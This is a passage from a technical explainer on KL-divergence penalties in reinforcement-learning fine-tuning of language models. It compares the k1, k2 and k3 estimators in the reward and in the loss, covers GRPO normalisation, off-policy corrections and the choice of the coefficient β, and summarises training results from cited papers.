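| k2 in the reward | that of k2's average, minus reverse KL | −0.281 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | reverse KL | −0.549 | −0.396 |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.149 | +0.404 |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL | −0.400 | −0.800 |

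When the policy is at (0.5, 0.5), k3 in the reward pulls it toward the reference with about a quarter of the correct strength. At (0.1, 0.9), it pushes the policy away from the reference. There, k3 is 5.8 for A and 1.3 for B, so A, which the reference prefers, gets the larger penalty, and training makes it even less likely.

k3's failure in the reward comes from its sign. A policy gradient makes a response less likely when its penalty is above average. When the policy picks a token less often than the reference would, k1 is negative and acts as a bonus, so the token becomes more common. k3 is never negative, so it penalises the policy for picking that token, which is the very thing that would bring the two models closer. The property that makes k3 attractive for measuring the divergence makes it harmful in the reward.

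In this example the push reverses once $p$ falls below about 0.27. It is also in the wrong direction when A is too common. At $p=0.95$, the k3 of A is 0.001 and that of B is 0.31, so training makes B rarer, although the policy already gives B only half the reference's probability. Under this penalty alone, a policy that starts between 0.27 and 0.9 moves towards 0.9, but if anything carries it past 0.9, it keeps moving towards $p=1$.

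k3 in the loss always points the right way, and at (0.1, 0.9) it pulls twice as hard as the reverse KL would. The gap widens as the policy drops an option. At (0.001, 0.999) the forward-KL gradient is −0.899 and the reverse-KL gradient is −0.009. Nearly all of that forward pull comes from the one sample in a thousand that happens to be A, with a weight of −899, so a batch without an A gets almost none of it.

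Shah and colleagues measured the bias of the gradient estimates in a small model that writes strings of zeros and ones. Two parameters and the number of ones so far determine the probability that the next digit is a one, so they could calculate the true gradient for comparison. They ran 200 trials of 1,000 strings each. The bias was low for k1 in the reward, but high for k1 in the loss and for k3 in either place. It was highest for k3 in the reward.

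### From one token to a whole response

Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action. In practice, code calculates the penalty one token at a time, and then it matters that each token changes the context for those after it. Tang and Munos give the gradient of the sequence-level KL as

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T}k_{1,s}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

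The inner sum starts at $t$ because a token can't affect the divergence at earlier positions, so those terms average to zero. The term with $s=t$ is the token's own divergence. The terms with $s>t$ account for how the token affects which contexts come later and how far apart the two models are in them.

To see what the later terms do, suppose the first token is A or B, and the policy and the reference both give each a probability of 0.5. After A, the two models give the next token the same probabilities. After B, the policy gives the two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.511 nats. Since B has probability 0.5, the sequence-level KL is half of that, or 0.255 nats.

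Raising the probability of A would lower this divergence, because the policy would reach the context after B less often. The gradient for the first token's logit is $0.25\times(0-0.511)=-0.128$. With a token-level loss, that gradient is zero because the two models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so the loss corrects the policy only after B. A penalty in the reward corrects the policy after B and also makes B less likely.

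In PPO-style training, the return at each token sums the penalties from that token to the end of the response, so with no discounting it contains the whole inner sum. A token-level loss contains only the $s=t$ term, even with k2. To get the full gradient from k2, the code has to sum the log-ratios over the response before squaring, because squaring each token's log-ratio first gives the token-level gradient.

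*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the omission occurs with any penalty that is a sum over tokens, not only the KL. Differentiating each token's penalty separately leaves out the gradient term for later positions, even when the samples are perfectly on-policy.

With k3 in the loss, the average gradient at each position is that of the forward KL between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, but the contexts come from the policy's own responses. The sequence-level forward KL would average over responses sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that GRPO's penalty doesn't give even part of the gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

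### Group normalisation in GRPO

These results seem to favour k1 in the reward, but in GRPO, putting the penalty there makes all tokens in a response share one penalty. GRPO has no value function, so the code subtracts β times the summed k1 of each response from its reward, then normalises the results within the group. The penalty applied to each token therefore includes the part from earlier tokens, which adds noise to the gradient but doesn't change it on average.

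Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, with summed k1 values of 4, 6, 8 and 10. With rewards alone their advantages would be zero. With the penalty in the reward, the only differences between them are differences in k1, and normalising gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These numbers are the same for β = 0.1 and β = 0.001, because β multiplies both the differences and their standard deviation. A prompt that the policy always gets right thus applies the penalty at full strength, however small the coefficient. (A small constant that some code adds to the standard deviation softens this when β is tiny.)

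Yao and colleagues object to this placement on more general grounds. They show that, for right-or-wrong rewards and a pass rate of $q$, GRPO's average gradient is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt q$, whereas plain reward maximisation follows the gradient of $q$. Because that function is nonlinear, subtracting the penalty before normalising changes the objective. They propose calculating the advantage from the unpenalised rewards and then subtracting β times the sum of k1 over the current and later tokens.

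Whether the change is a distortion depends on which objective the developer wants. With the penalty in the loss, GRPO divides only the reward by the standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty varies by prompt. After the division, a correct answer scores 2 units higher than a wrong one when half the group is correct, and about 8 units higher when one response in 64 is correct, while the penalty stays at β per nat. With the penalty in the reward, GRPO divides both by the same standard deviation. For any one prompt, the update then has the same direction as the gradient of the original objective, $\mathbb E[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and only its size changes.

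Normalisation does distort the length of the updates, though. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, $R-\beta k_1$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. As the policy approaches that optimum, the standard deviation of $R-\beta k_1$ within a group shrinks towards zero. Dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences, so the updates don't shrink as they should. Dr. GRPO, a variant in Liu and colleagues' comparison, avoids this by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

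### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

Because k3 in the loss follows the forward KL, it also leads to a different trained policy. Treat the response as a single choice again, and maximise $\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another makes no difference, so $R(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)/\pi(y)$ must equal the same number $\lambda$ for every response. Solving for the policy gives the form that Tang and Munos state:

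$$\pi^*_{\rm fwd}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. The reverse-KL optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ instead. In the earlier example with two responses (reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, rewards 0 and 1), the better response ends up with these probabilities:

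| β | Reverse-KL optimum | Forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

At the larger coefficients, the policy moves further under the forward KL than under the reverse KL. At β = 0.1 it moves less far, and the worse response keeps a probability of 0.09, compared with 0.0004 under the reverse KL. As β shrinks, this probability falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward KL and exponentially under the reverse KL.

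Tang and Munos confirmed the difference by adding random rewards to their experiment, in which a policy chooses among 100 options. With k3 in the loss, the policy settled closer to $\pi^*_{\rm fwd}$ as they used more samples per update, while its divergence from the reverse-KL optimum levelled off.

The two penalties differ most on responses that are very unlikely under the reference. In the earlier example, one response has a reference probability of one in a billion and the only nonzero reward, 1. Under the reverse KL, β must be below about 0.048 for that response to reach a probability of one half. Under the forward KL, the other responses have a total probability below β, since $\lambda$ is above 1, so the rare response already has more than half at β = 0.5, almost regardless of its reference probability. The forward KL penalizes the policy for moving away from responses that are likely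 under the reference, but it adds no extra penalty for text that is nearly impossible under the reference. That makes it a poor guard against a reward model's errors on strange text, at least at the exact optimum.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyse the forward-KL penalty together with group normalisation in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* They look for policies that GRPO's update would leave unchanged, ignoring clipping. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, they find that the better answer's probability has a floor that depends only on β. Solving their condition for an unchanged policy gives a floor of $1/(1+\beta^2)$, which is 0.998 at β = 0.04, a default they cite from the training library TRL. They conclude that at such values the reward may largely determine the result.

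Vojnovic and Yun also show that using the reverse KL as the penalty brings back the exponential form, although the solution may then not be unique. Dropping the division by the standard deviation as well gives the standard RLHF optimum.

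## Choosing an estimator and placement: what training runs show

Based on the gradients, k1 in the loss should add noise without restraining the policy, k3 in the reward should do harm, and k3 in the loss should restrain the policy but with the wrong divergence. Shah and colleagues trained language models with each of these three setups and compared them with k1 in the reward.

### Four combinations on mathematics problems

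The runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model already tuned to follow instructions. The training data was the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions, and a program checked the final answers. Each problem had five sampled responses of up to 1,024 tokens. RLOO calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other four from its reward. It does not divide by the standard deviation, so these runs avoid the distortion that a penalty in the reward causes in GRPO. The reference model was the starting model, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

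With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen trained normally at 0.05 and became unstable at 1. The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about the coefficients in between.

A term with an average gradient of zero can do this because its gradient cancels over infinitely many samples but not over one batch. Suppose three of the five responses are correct. RLOO gives those an advantage of 0.5 and the two wrong ones −0.75. Differentiating k1 subtracts β from the weight of every sampled token. At β = 0.05 the weights barely change, to 0.45 and −0.80. At β = 1 they become −0.5 and −1.75, so the update pushes down every response in the group, including the correct ones.

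k3 in the reward collapsed, partly or completely, at every β and in both models. This fits the sign problem in its gradient.

The other two combinations, k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward, were both stable, and with both a smaller β gave higher scores. Shah and colleagues then compared the trained models on two mathematics tests and on the college physics, chemistry and biology questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They sampled 32 answers to each question and repeated everything with three seeds. k1 in the reward came out ahead on average for both models:

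| Model | Gain on mathematics | Gain on college science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, β not stated | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains over k3 in the loss, so 19% would raise a score of 50 to about 59.5. The two models show opposite patterns. If the correct gradient helped mainly by protecting knowledge outside the training task, both models should have gained more in science.

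Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, so it can test whether the gradient is the cause. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1, once with k1 and once with k3. Both runs beat k3 in the loss alone. The best result on mathematics still came from k1 in the reward alone, and the best on science came from k3 in both places.

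They also trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on CodeIO, where the model must work out a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running it. At β = 0.1, k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance. The best run had no penalty, so on this task even a correctly implemented penalty reduced performance somewhat.

Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and policy entropy at several checkpoints of the Qwen runs to find out why k1 in the reward beats k3 in the loss. Forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, and entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They write that neither observation directly explains the difference in scores and that it needs further analysis.

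### Close to the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos found no such gap when they trained an 8B Llama 3 model on the same MATH problems. But they compared the penalties differently, by plotting training reward against measured sequence-level KL, which shows how much reward a run gains per nat of drift. Two penalties that give the same reward at each level of drift lie on the same curve, even if one requires a larger β to reach the same point.

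Putting k1 in the loss was the least efficient option at every β, as expected. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. Tang and Munos suspect this is because the policy stayed so near the reference that the forward and reverse KL were almost equal. They think the choice might matter in long reasoning runs, where the policy can move much further, but they did not test one.

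They did test a large divergence, with a 70B model as the reference and an 8B model as the policy. They used on-policy distillation, in which the 8B model generated responses and was trained only to match the 70B model, with no reward. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. k3's weight levels off near 1 on tokens to which the 8B model gives much higher probability than the 70B model does, so k3 barely corrects the mistakes that dominate the reverse KL.

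Counting each token's effect on later tokens also helped. The sequence-level gradient lowered the divergence faster than the best token-level one, and reducing its noise made it faster still. Tang and Munos reduced the noise in two ways, by subtracting the average summed log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt and by dropping the terms for earlier tokens.

A distillation run starts far from its reference, whereas an RL run starts at zero divergence from its reference and the penalty discourages it from moving away. The distillation result is therefore most relevant to long RL runs with a weak penalty.

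### A strong penalty

Liu and colleagues set β high, at 0.5, more than twelve times the 0.04 that Vojnovic and Yun cite as a default. They trained the 7B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5-Math with fully on-policy GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics prompts. They compared three KL estimates, each used in the loss, with training without a penalty. The table gives average scores in per cent on mathematics tests and on three general tests.

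| Model and tests | Before training | No penalty | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 19.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| 7B, general | 15.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 16.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B, general | 3.3 | 28.7 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

On mathematics, k1 in the loss did about as well as no penalty. In the 7B run, the policy trained with k1 in the loss drifted further from the reference late in training than the policy trained without a penalty. Tang and Munos saw something similar in their toy problem with 100 options, where the noise from k1 in the loss made the divergence grow.

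These runs were more stable than those of Shah and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the scale of the advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages in a group have a standard deviation of 1. With right-or-wrong rewards and five responses, RLOO's advantages have a standard deviation of about 0.6 at most. The same β therefore adds more noise relative to the advantages under RLOO.

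k2 in the loss held the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with steadier rewards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for that reason. The benchmark scores don't favour it. k3 was ahead in all four rows, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points.

The general scores need some care, because at least one of the three tests probably measured answer formatting as well as knowledge. ARC-Challenge consists mostly of four-option science questions, so guessing earns about 25%. The 7B base model scored 18.2% before RL and 81.7% after RL without a penalty. Training on 7,300 mathematics prompts is unlikely to have taught it that much science. More likely, the base model often failed to give its answer in a form that the grader could read, and RL fixed this. With k2 or k3 at β = 0.5, the score was only about 30%, so the penalty seems to have kept the model close to its original behavior, including its bad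 formatting.

The same effect could explain part of Shah and colleagues' results. Qwen2.5-7B, which is also a base model, showed the large gain in science, while Llama, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained little there. If this guess is right, some of the 19% measures how well a run learned to answer multiple-choice questions rather than how well it protected knowledge.

### What would reconcile the findings

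Shah and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared estimators at the same β, but this does not mean the penalties were equally strong. In the earlier example with two responses (reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, rewards 0 and 1), a forward-KL penalty with β = 0.5 gives the better response a probability of 0.59 at the optimum. A reverse-KL penalty gives the same policy at β = 0.39. With only two responses, the two penalties produce the same set of policies as β varies, yet a comparison at equal β would still show one of them doing better.

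In both papers, the run that appears to have moved further from the reference policy also scored higher. Liu and colleagues found this with k3, which drifted more than k2. In the runs of Shah and colleagues, k1 in the reward ended with lower entropy and a higher forward KL than k3 in the loss, which suggests that it had moved further. They had already found that looser penalties score better, so part of k1's advantage may come from a weaker restraint. This is not certain, because k3 in the loss directly minimises a token-level forward KL and would keep the forward KL lower even if the two policies had the same reverse KL.

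Their comparison also changes two things at once. k1 in the reward uses the reverse KL and counts each token's effect on later tokens, while k3 in the loss does neither. k2 in the loss, applied token by token as GRPO code normally does, uses the reverse KL but ignores effects on later tokens, so testing it can separate the two changes. Liu and colleagues found that switching to the reverse KL alone did not raise scores, at least with a very strong penalty. In the distillation runs each change helped, but the only goal there was a lower reverse KL.

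To settle this, someone would need to sweep β for k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss and k3 in the loss, and plot test scores against the measured reverse KL. Tang and Munos plotted training reward this way near the reference, and the difference between the correct gradient and k3 disappeared. If it also disappeared at 10 or 50 nats, the advantage of k1 in the reward would come from tuning. If it remained, developers would have a good reason to move the penalty out of GRPO's loss.

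### Samples from an older policy

PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step the samples come from an older policy. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the importance ratio, $w_t=\pi/\pi_{\rm old}$, but leaves the ratio off the KL term. Zhang and colleagues give the corrected term, which is $w_t\,k_{3,t}$ in place of $k_{3,t}$. Since $\nabla w_t=w_t\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

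$$\nabla(w_tk_{3,t})=w_t\,(k_{3,t}+1-r_t)\,\nabla\log\pi=-w_t\log r_t\,\nabla\log\pi$$

This is the weight of k1 multiplied by the importance ratio. The correction therefore changes the penalty even on the first step, when $w_t=1$. Differentiating the ratio supplies the sampling term that k3 in the loss normally lacks, so the token-level penalty becomes the reverse KL. This works only if the code lets gradients flow through the ratio. If it treats $w_t$ as a constant, the weight is $w_t(1-r_t)$ and the penalty remains the forward KL.

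Suppose the reference and the old policy both gave a token a probability of 0.5, and later updates have cut it to 0.05. Then $r$ is 10 and $w$ is 0.1. GRPO's KL term gives the token a weight of −9, and the corrected term gives it −0.23. Both terms push the token's probability back up, but GRPO's pushes about forty times as hard. In the opposite case, the reference and the old policy gave the token 0.05 and the current policy gives it 0.5. GRPO's weight is then 0.9 and the corrected weight is 23, so GRPO's term pushes the probability back down far too weakly.

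The correction also makes updates noisier when the samples are stale, because a single token can have a large weight, such as 23. Liu and colleagues suggest clipping the KL term in the same way as the reward term, and they offer two versions. The first subtracts β times the KL weight from the advantage, then applies the ratio and the clipping to the result. PPO-style code with k1 in the reward already does this. The second gives the penalty its own ratio and clipping range.

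The per-token ratio only partly corrects for off-policy sampling. It accounts for how often the old policy chose the current token, but not for the earlier tokens, which also came from the old policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios over the whole response, and that product is very noisy for long responses. Shah and colleagues give this noise as the reason implementations use token-level ratios in practice. They add that none of the four combinations they tested has an unbiased gradient when the samples are off-policy.

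Zhang and colleagues built their corrected gradients into a method called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG) and trained Qwen3-4B with it on 13,900 mathematics problems, with a context of 8,000 tokens. They compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The test questions came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. These are the scores in per cent after 400 steps, averaged over 32 attempts per question:

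| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.4 | 47.0 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.1 | 50.7 |

The REINFORCE versions clip the importance ratio, treat the whole weight as a constant and multiply it by $\log\pi$. The best of them beat DAPO by 6 points on AIME 2025. RPG with the reverse KL and an ordinary differentiable loss also has the right importance weights in its gradient, but it ended at 45.4% on AIME 2024, 9 points below DAPO.

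These gains are hard to attribute to the missing ratio. RPG measures the divergence from a recent copy of the policy, which it replaces at intervals, so its penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves from the starting model. RPG also uses DAPO's prompt filtering and a wider clipping range than the GRPO baseline. A fair test of the ratio would be to run GRPO twice with the same fixed reference, changing only $w_t$.

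### Asynchronous training

Stale samples are a larger problem in asynchronous training, where some machines generate responses while others update the model, and neither group waits for the other. This saves time, but the policy that generates a response may be many updates behind the one trained on it. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested lags of 5, 10 and 20 with β set to 0.005, a tenth of the smallest coefficient in their on-policy runs, and used Dr. GRPO to compute advantages.

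Training without a penalty was unstable. Adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss made it stable, but adding k1 to the loss or k3 to the reward did not. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of 10 gave the same result, and there k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test.

A small penalty could help here by keeping the learner and the lagging generator near the same fixed model. They would then stay near each other, which would keep the importance ratios close to 1. Shah and colleagues do not test this explanation.

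Off-policy samples also change what the faulty combinations do. With no importance ratio, the average gradient of k1 in the loss is no longer zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm old}}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm old}\|\pi)$$

Training moves against this gradient, which increases the divergence from the policy that generated the samples. A larger lag strengthens this effect. k3 in the loss is safer because its minimum is at the reference, whichever policy generated the samples. This may be why it stays stable with a lag of 20 despite the missing ratio.

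Results with milder staleness follow the same pattern. When Shah and colleagues generated 1,024 samples at a time and updated on 256 of them per step, k1 in the reward stayed stable, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were more unstable than in the on-policy runs.

### Which combination to use

For a developer who has already decided to have a penalty, these results support the following choices.

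| Situation | Combination | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, RLOO or Dr. GRPO, on-policy | k1 in the reward | Moderate. The gradient is correct and Shah and colleagues got better scores on two models, but only at equal β |
| GRPO that divides by the standard deviation | k2 in the loss, or k3 in the loss with a differentiated importance ratio | Strong for the token-level gradient, weak for scores. k3 slightly outscored k2 in the runs of Liu and colleagues |
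| Small β, policy stays near the reference | k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss | Moderate. Tang and Munos saw no practical difference, on one model |
| Policy far from the reference, or distillation | k1 in the reward, counting later tokens, with a baseline from the other responses | Moderate for limiting the reverse KL, from theory and one distillation experiment |
| Asynchronous training with stale samples | k1 in the reward with the importance ratio, and a small β; k3 in the loss also works | Moderate. Two models and two tasks, all from one paper |
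| Any | Avoid k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward | Strong. The theory and the training runs agree |

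## Setting a fixed coefficient

The simplest approach is to choose one value of β and keep it for the whole run. Copying that value from a published recipe is risky. β is measured in units of reward per nat of KL divergence, so the right value depends on how the code scales the reward and calculates the KL.

### Why a value does not transfer

An average drift of 0.01 nats per token, as in the earlier example, comes to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens. If the code subtracts the summed penalty from the reward, β = 0.001 costs 0.01 and β = 0.05 costs 0.5. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first cost is barely noticeable and the second takes half of what a correct answer earns. The same drift per token costs more or less depending on the length of the response:

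| Response length | KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.001, summed | Cost at β = 0.05, summed | Cost at β = 0.05, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 8,000 tokens | 80 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.0005 |

A KL penalty summed over tokens becomes stricter as responses get longer. Reasoning models often write longer responses as training goes on, and a policy whose responses grow from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens has to cut its average KL per token to an eighth to keep the total penalty the same.

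Averaging the KL penalty over tokens instead of summing it divides the effective coefficient by the response length. On 1,000-token responses, matching a summed β of 0.05 would take an averaged β of 50. The sample code in Lambert's *Regularization* sums the token log-probabilities before subtracting them. Changing that sum to a mean would weaken the penalty a thousandfold at that length without causing an error. The "mean" setting in PyTorch's built-in KL function would weaken it further, because it also divides by the vocabulary size. Lambert's code uses "batchmean", which divides only by the number of responses.

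In its loss, GRPO divides both the reward term and the KL term by the length of the response, so the balance between them within a response is still β per nat of summed token-level KL. Comparing a logged KL term of 0.0005 with an advantage of 1 understates the KL term's relative weight, because the loss divides the advantage by the length too. The factor of 1,000 returns if a variant stops dividing the reward term by the length but still averages the KL term.

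The reward's scale matters just as much, and learned reward models have no natural scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first summary. A difference of 1 predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. They shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), likewise shifts the scores so that its demonstrations average zero. Shifting doesn't change the spread of the scores, so β in these papers is in log odds per nat, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' β is in standard deviations per nat. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.02 before normalisation would correspond to 0.01 after it.

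The placement of the penalty also affects the units of β. When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO normalises only the reward, so β = 0.04 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.02 per nat in units of the original reward when half the group is correct, and 0.005 when one response in 64 is correct.

### Some published values

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 0.03 for TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts. They put the summed log-ratio in the reward, and the summaries had at most 75 tokens. A one-standard-deviation gain in reward therefore offset the penalty for 10 nats on the news articles and 33 nats on the Reddit posts, or about 0.13 and 0.44 nats per token in a full-length summary.

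OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for most runs, after earlier trials with 0.01 and 0.03. OpenAI reports choosing the coefficient ad hoc, to reach a range of KL that it considered reasonable.

*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, with the k3 estimator in the loss and rewards divided by the group's standard deviation. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, open-instruct, a training library from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a static β of 0.05, also in the loss. He says current practice has gone back to a small static coefficient, or to none.

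These values are all between 0.02 and 0.1, but their effect depends on response length. At a summed β of 0.05, a reward of 1 offsets the penalty on 20 nats of KL divergence. That is 0.27 nats per token in a 75-token summary, 0.02 in a 1,000-token solution and 0.0025 in an 8,000-token chain of reasoning. A value that let a summariser move far from its reference model could keep a reasoning model very close to its own.

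### What sweeps found

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with PPO at a range of penalty strengths and asked people to judge the results. As the policies moved further from the reference, people preferred their summaries more often at first, then less often. The InstructGPT paper reports a logarithmic sweep of the coefficient in which values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both did poorly.

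A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point in the same number of steps, so the sweeps could be finding the best distance rather than the best penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) separated these two effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive for this kind of measurement, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then ran PPO against a proxy and scored the policy with both the proxy and the gold model.

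In most of their experiments, which had no KL penalty, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})}$, they found that

$$R_{\rm gold}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

fits the gold score well, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. (They call the second one β, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=a/b-1$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for instance, the gold score would peak at about 20 nats.

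In their fits, $a$ barely depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. Lowering $b$ in the example from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. So a better reward model can justify about twice the KL, even with the same reward scale, length and code. Policy size mattered much less, at least between the two sizes they tried. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to tune on a small model first.

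Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several KL penalty coefficients, and plotted the gold score against KL. A larger coefficient made the run settle at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without a penalty. They compare this to early stopping, since a developer could reach the same point by training without a penalty and saving a checkpoint along the way.

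At a given KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but no better gold scores, so the reward seen in training overstated their quality by more. One possible reason is that a penalised run needs more steps to reach the same KL, which leaves more time for the policy to exploit the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in all their other experiments because of this gap.

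There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers warn twice that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping was also active throughout, and it slows drift from the starting model even though it measures distance from a recent policy. The researchers say they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did. The result is also about a learned reward model, where the proxy and gold scores diverge.

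Gao and colleagues' result doesn't have to contradict the InstructGPT sweep, which found that β = 0 performed poorly. If a sweep compares runs only at the end of training, a run that peaked halfway through will look worse than it was at its best. Gao and colleagues looked at the whole training curve, where such a run may have had a checkpoint as good as any from the other runs. This explanation of the InstructGPT result is a guess, but it is a good reason to check intermediate checkpoints before concluding that a penalty helped.

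Later work supports parts of this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model, so the rise and fall are not peculiar to PPO. In these methods, the formula relates KL to the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic fit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that tuning β improved PPO's gold score, but that retraining the reward model during the run, with a correction for the change in the policy's text, gave a higher peak and a better gold score at a given KL. This is what one would expect if β mostly determines where on the curve a run ends up, and the quality of the reward model determines how high the curve goes.

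### The coefficient and diversity

A small β can have another drawback that doesn't show up in average reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask whether the optimum of the penalised objective is itself diverse, meaning that it gives every high-reward response a high probability. They start from the odds formula given earlier, in which the log odds between two responses at the optimum equal their log odds under the reference plus their difference in reward divided by β.

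If the reference model considers two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the better response $e^{0.1/0.001} = e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, which is more than $10^{43}$. If a developer gives 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 for a tidy format, the optimal policy at that coefficient practically never gives a correct answer in any other format, even if the developer meant the bonus as a slight preference.

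Two correct answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so no coefficient makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also holds under a forward-KL penalty.

With unequal rewards and unequal reference probabilities, exactly one value of β makes two responses equally likely:

$$\beta=\frac{R(y_2)-R(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2)}$$

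In their example, a policy chooses among 100 tokens. One good token has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better but rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy's preference between them switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. When they trained the policy, its preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Below about 0.061, the token with the 0.75 reward would get less than a tenth of the pair's combined probability. Raising β well above 0.132 keeps that token likelier than the rarer one, but also makes tokens with low rewards more likely. These thresholds scale with the reward, so multiplying the rewards by ten would move the switch to 1.32.

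They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of coefficients and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured.

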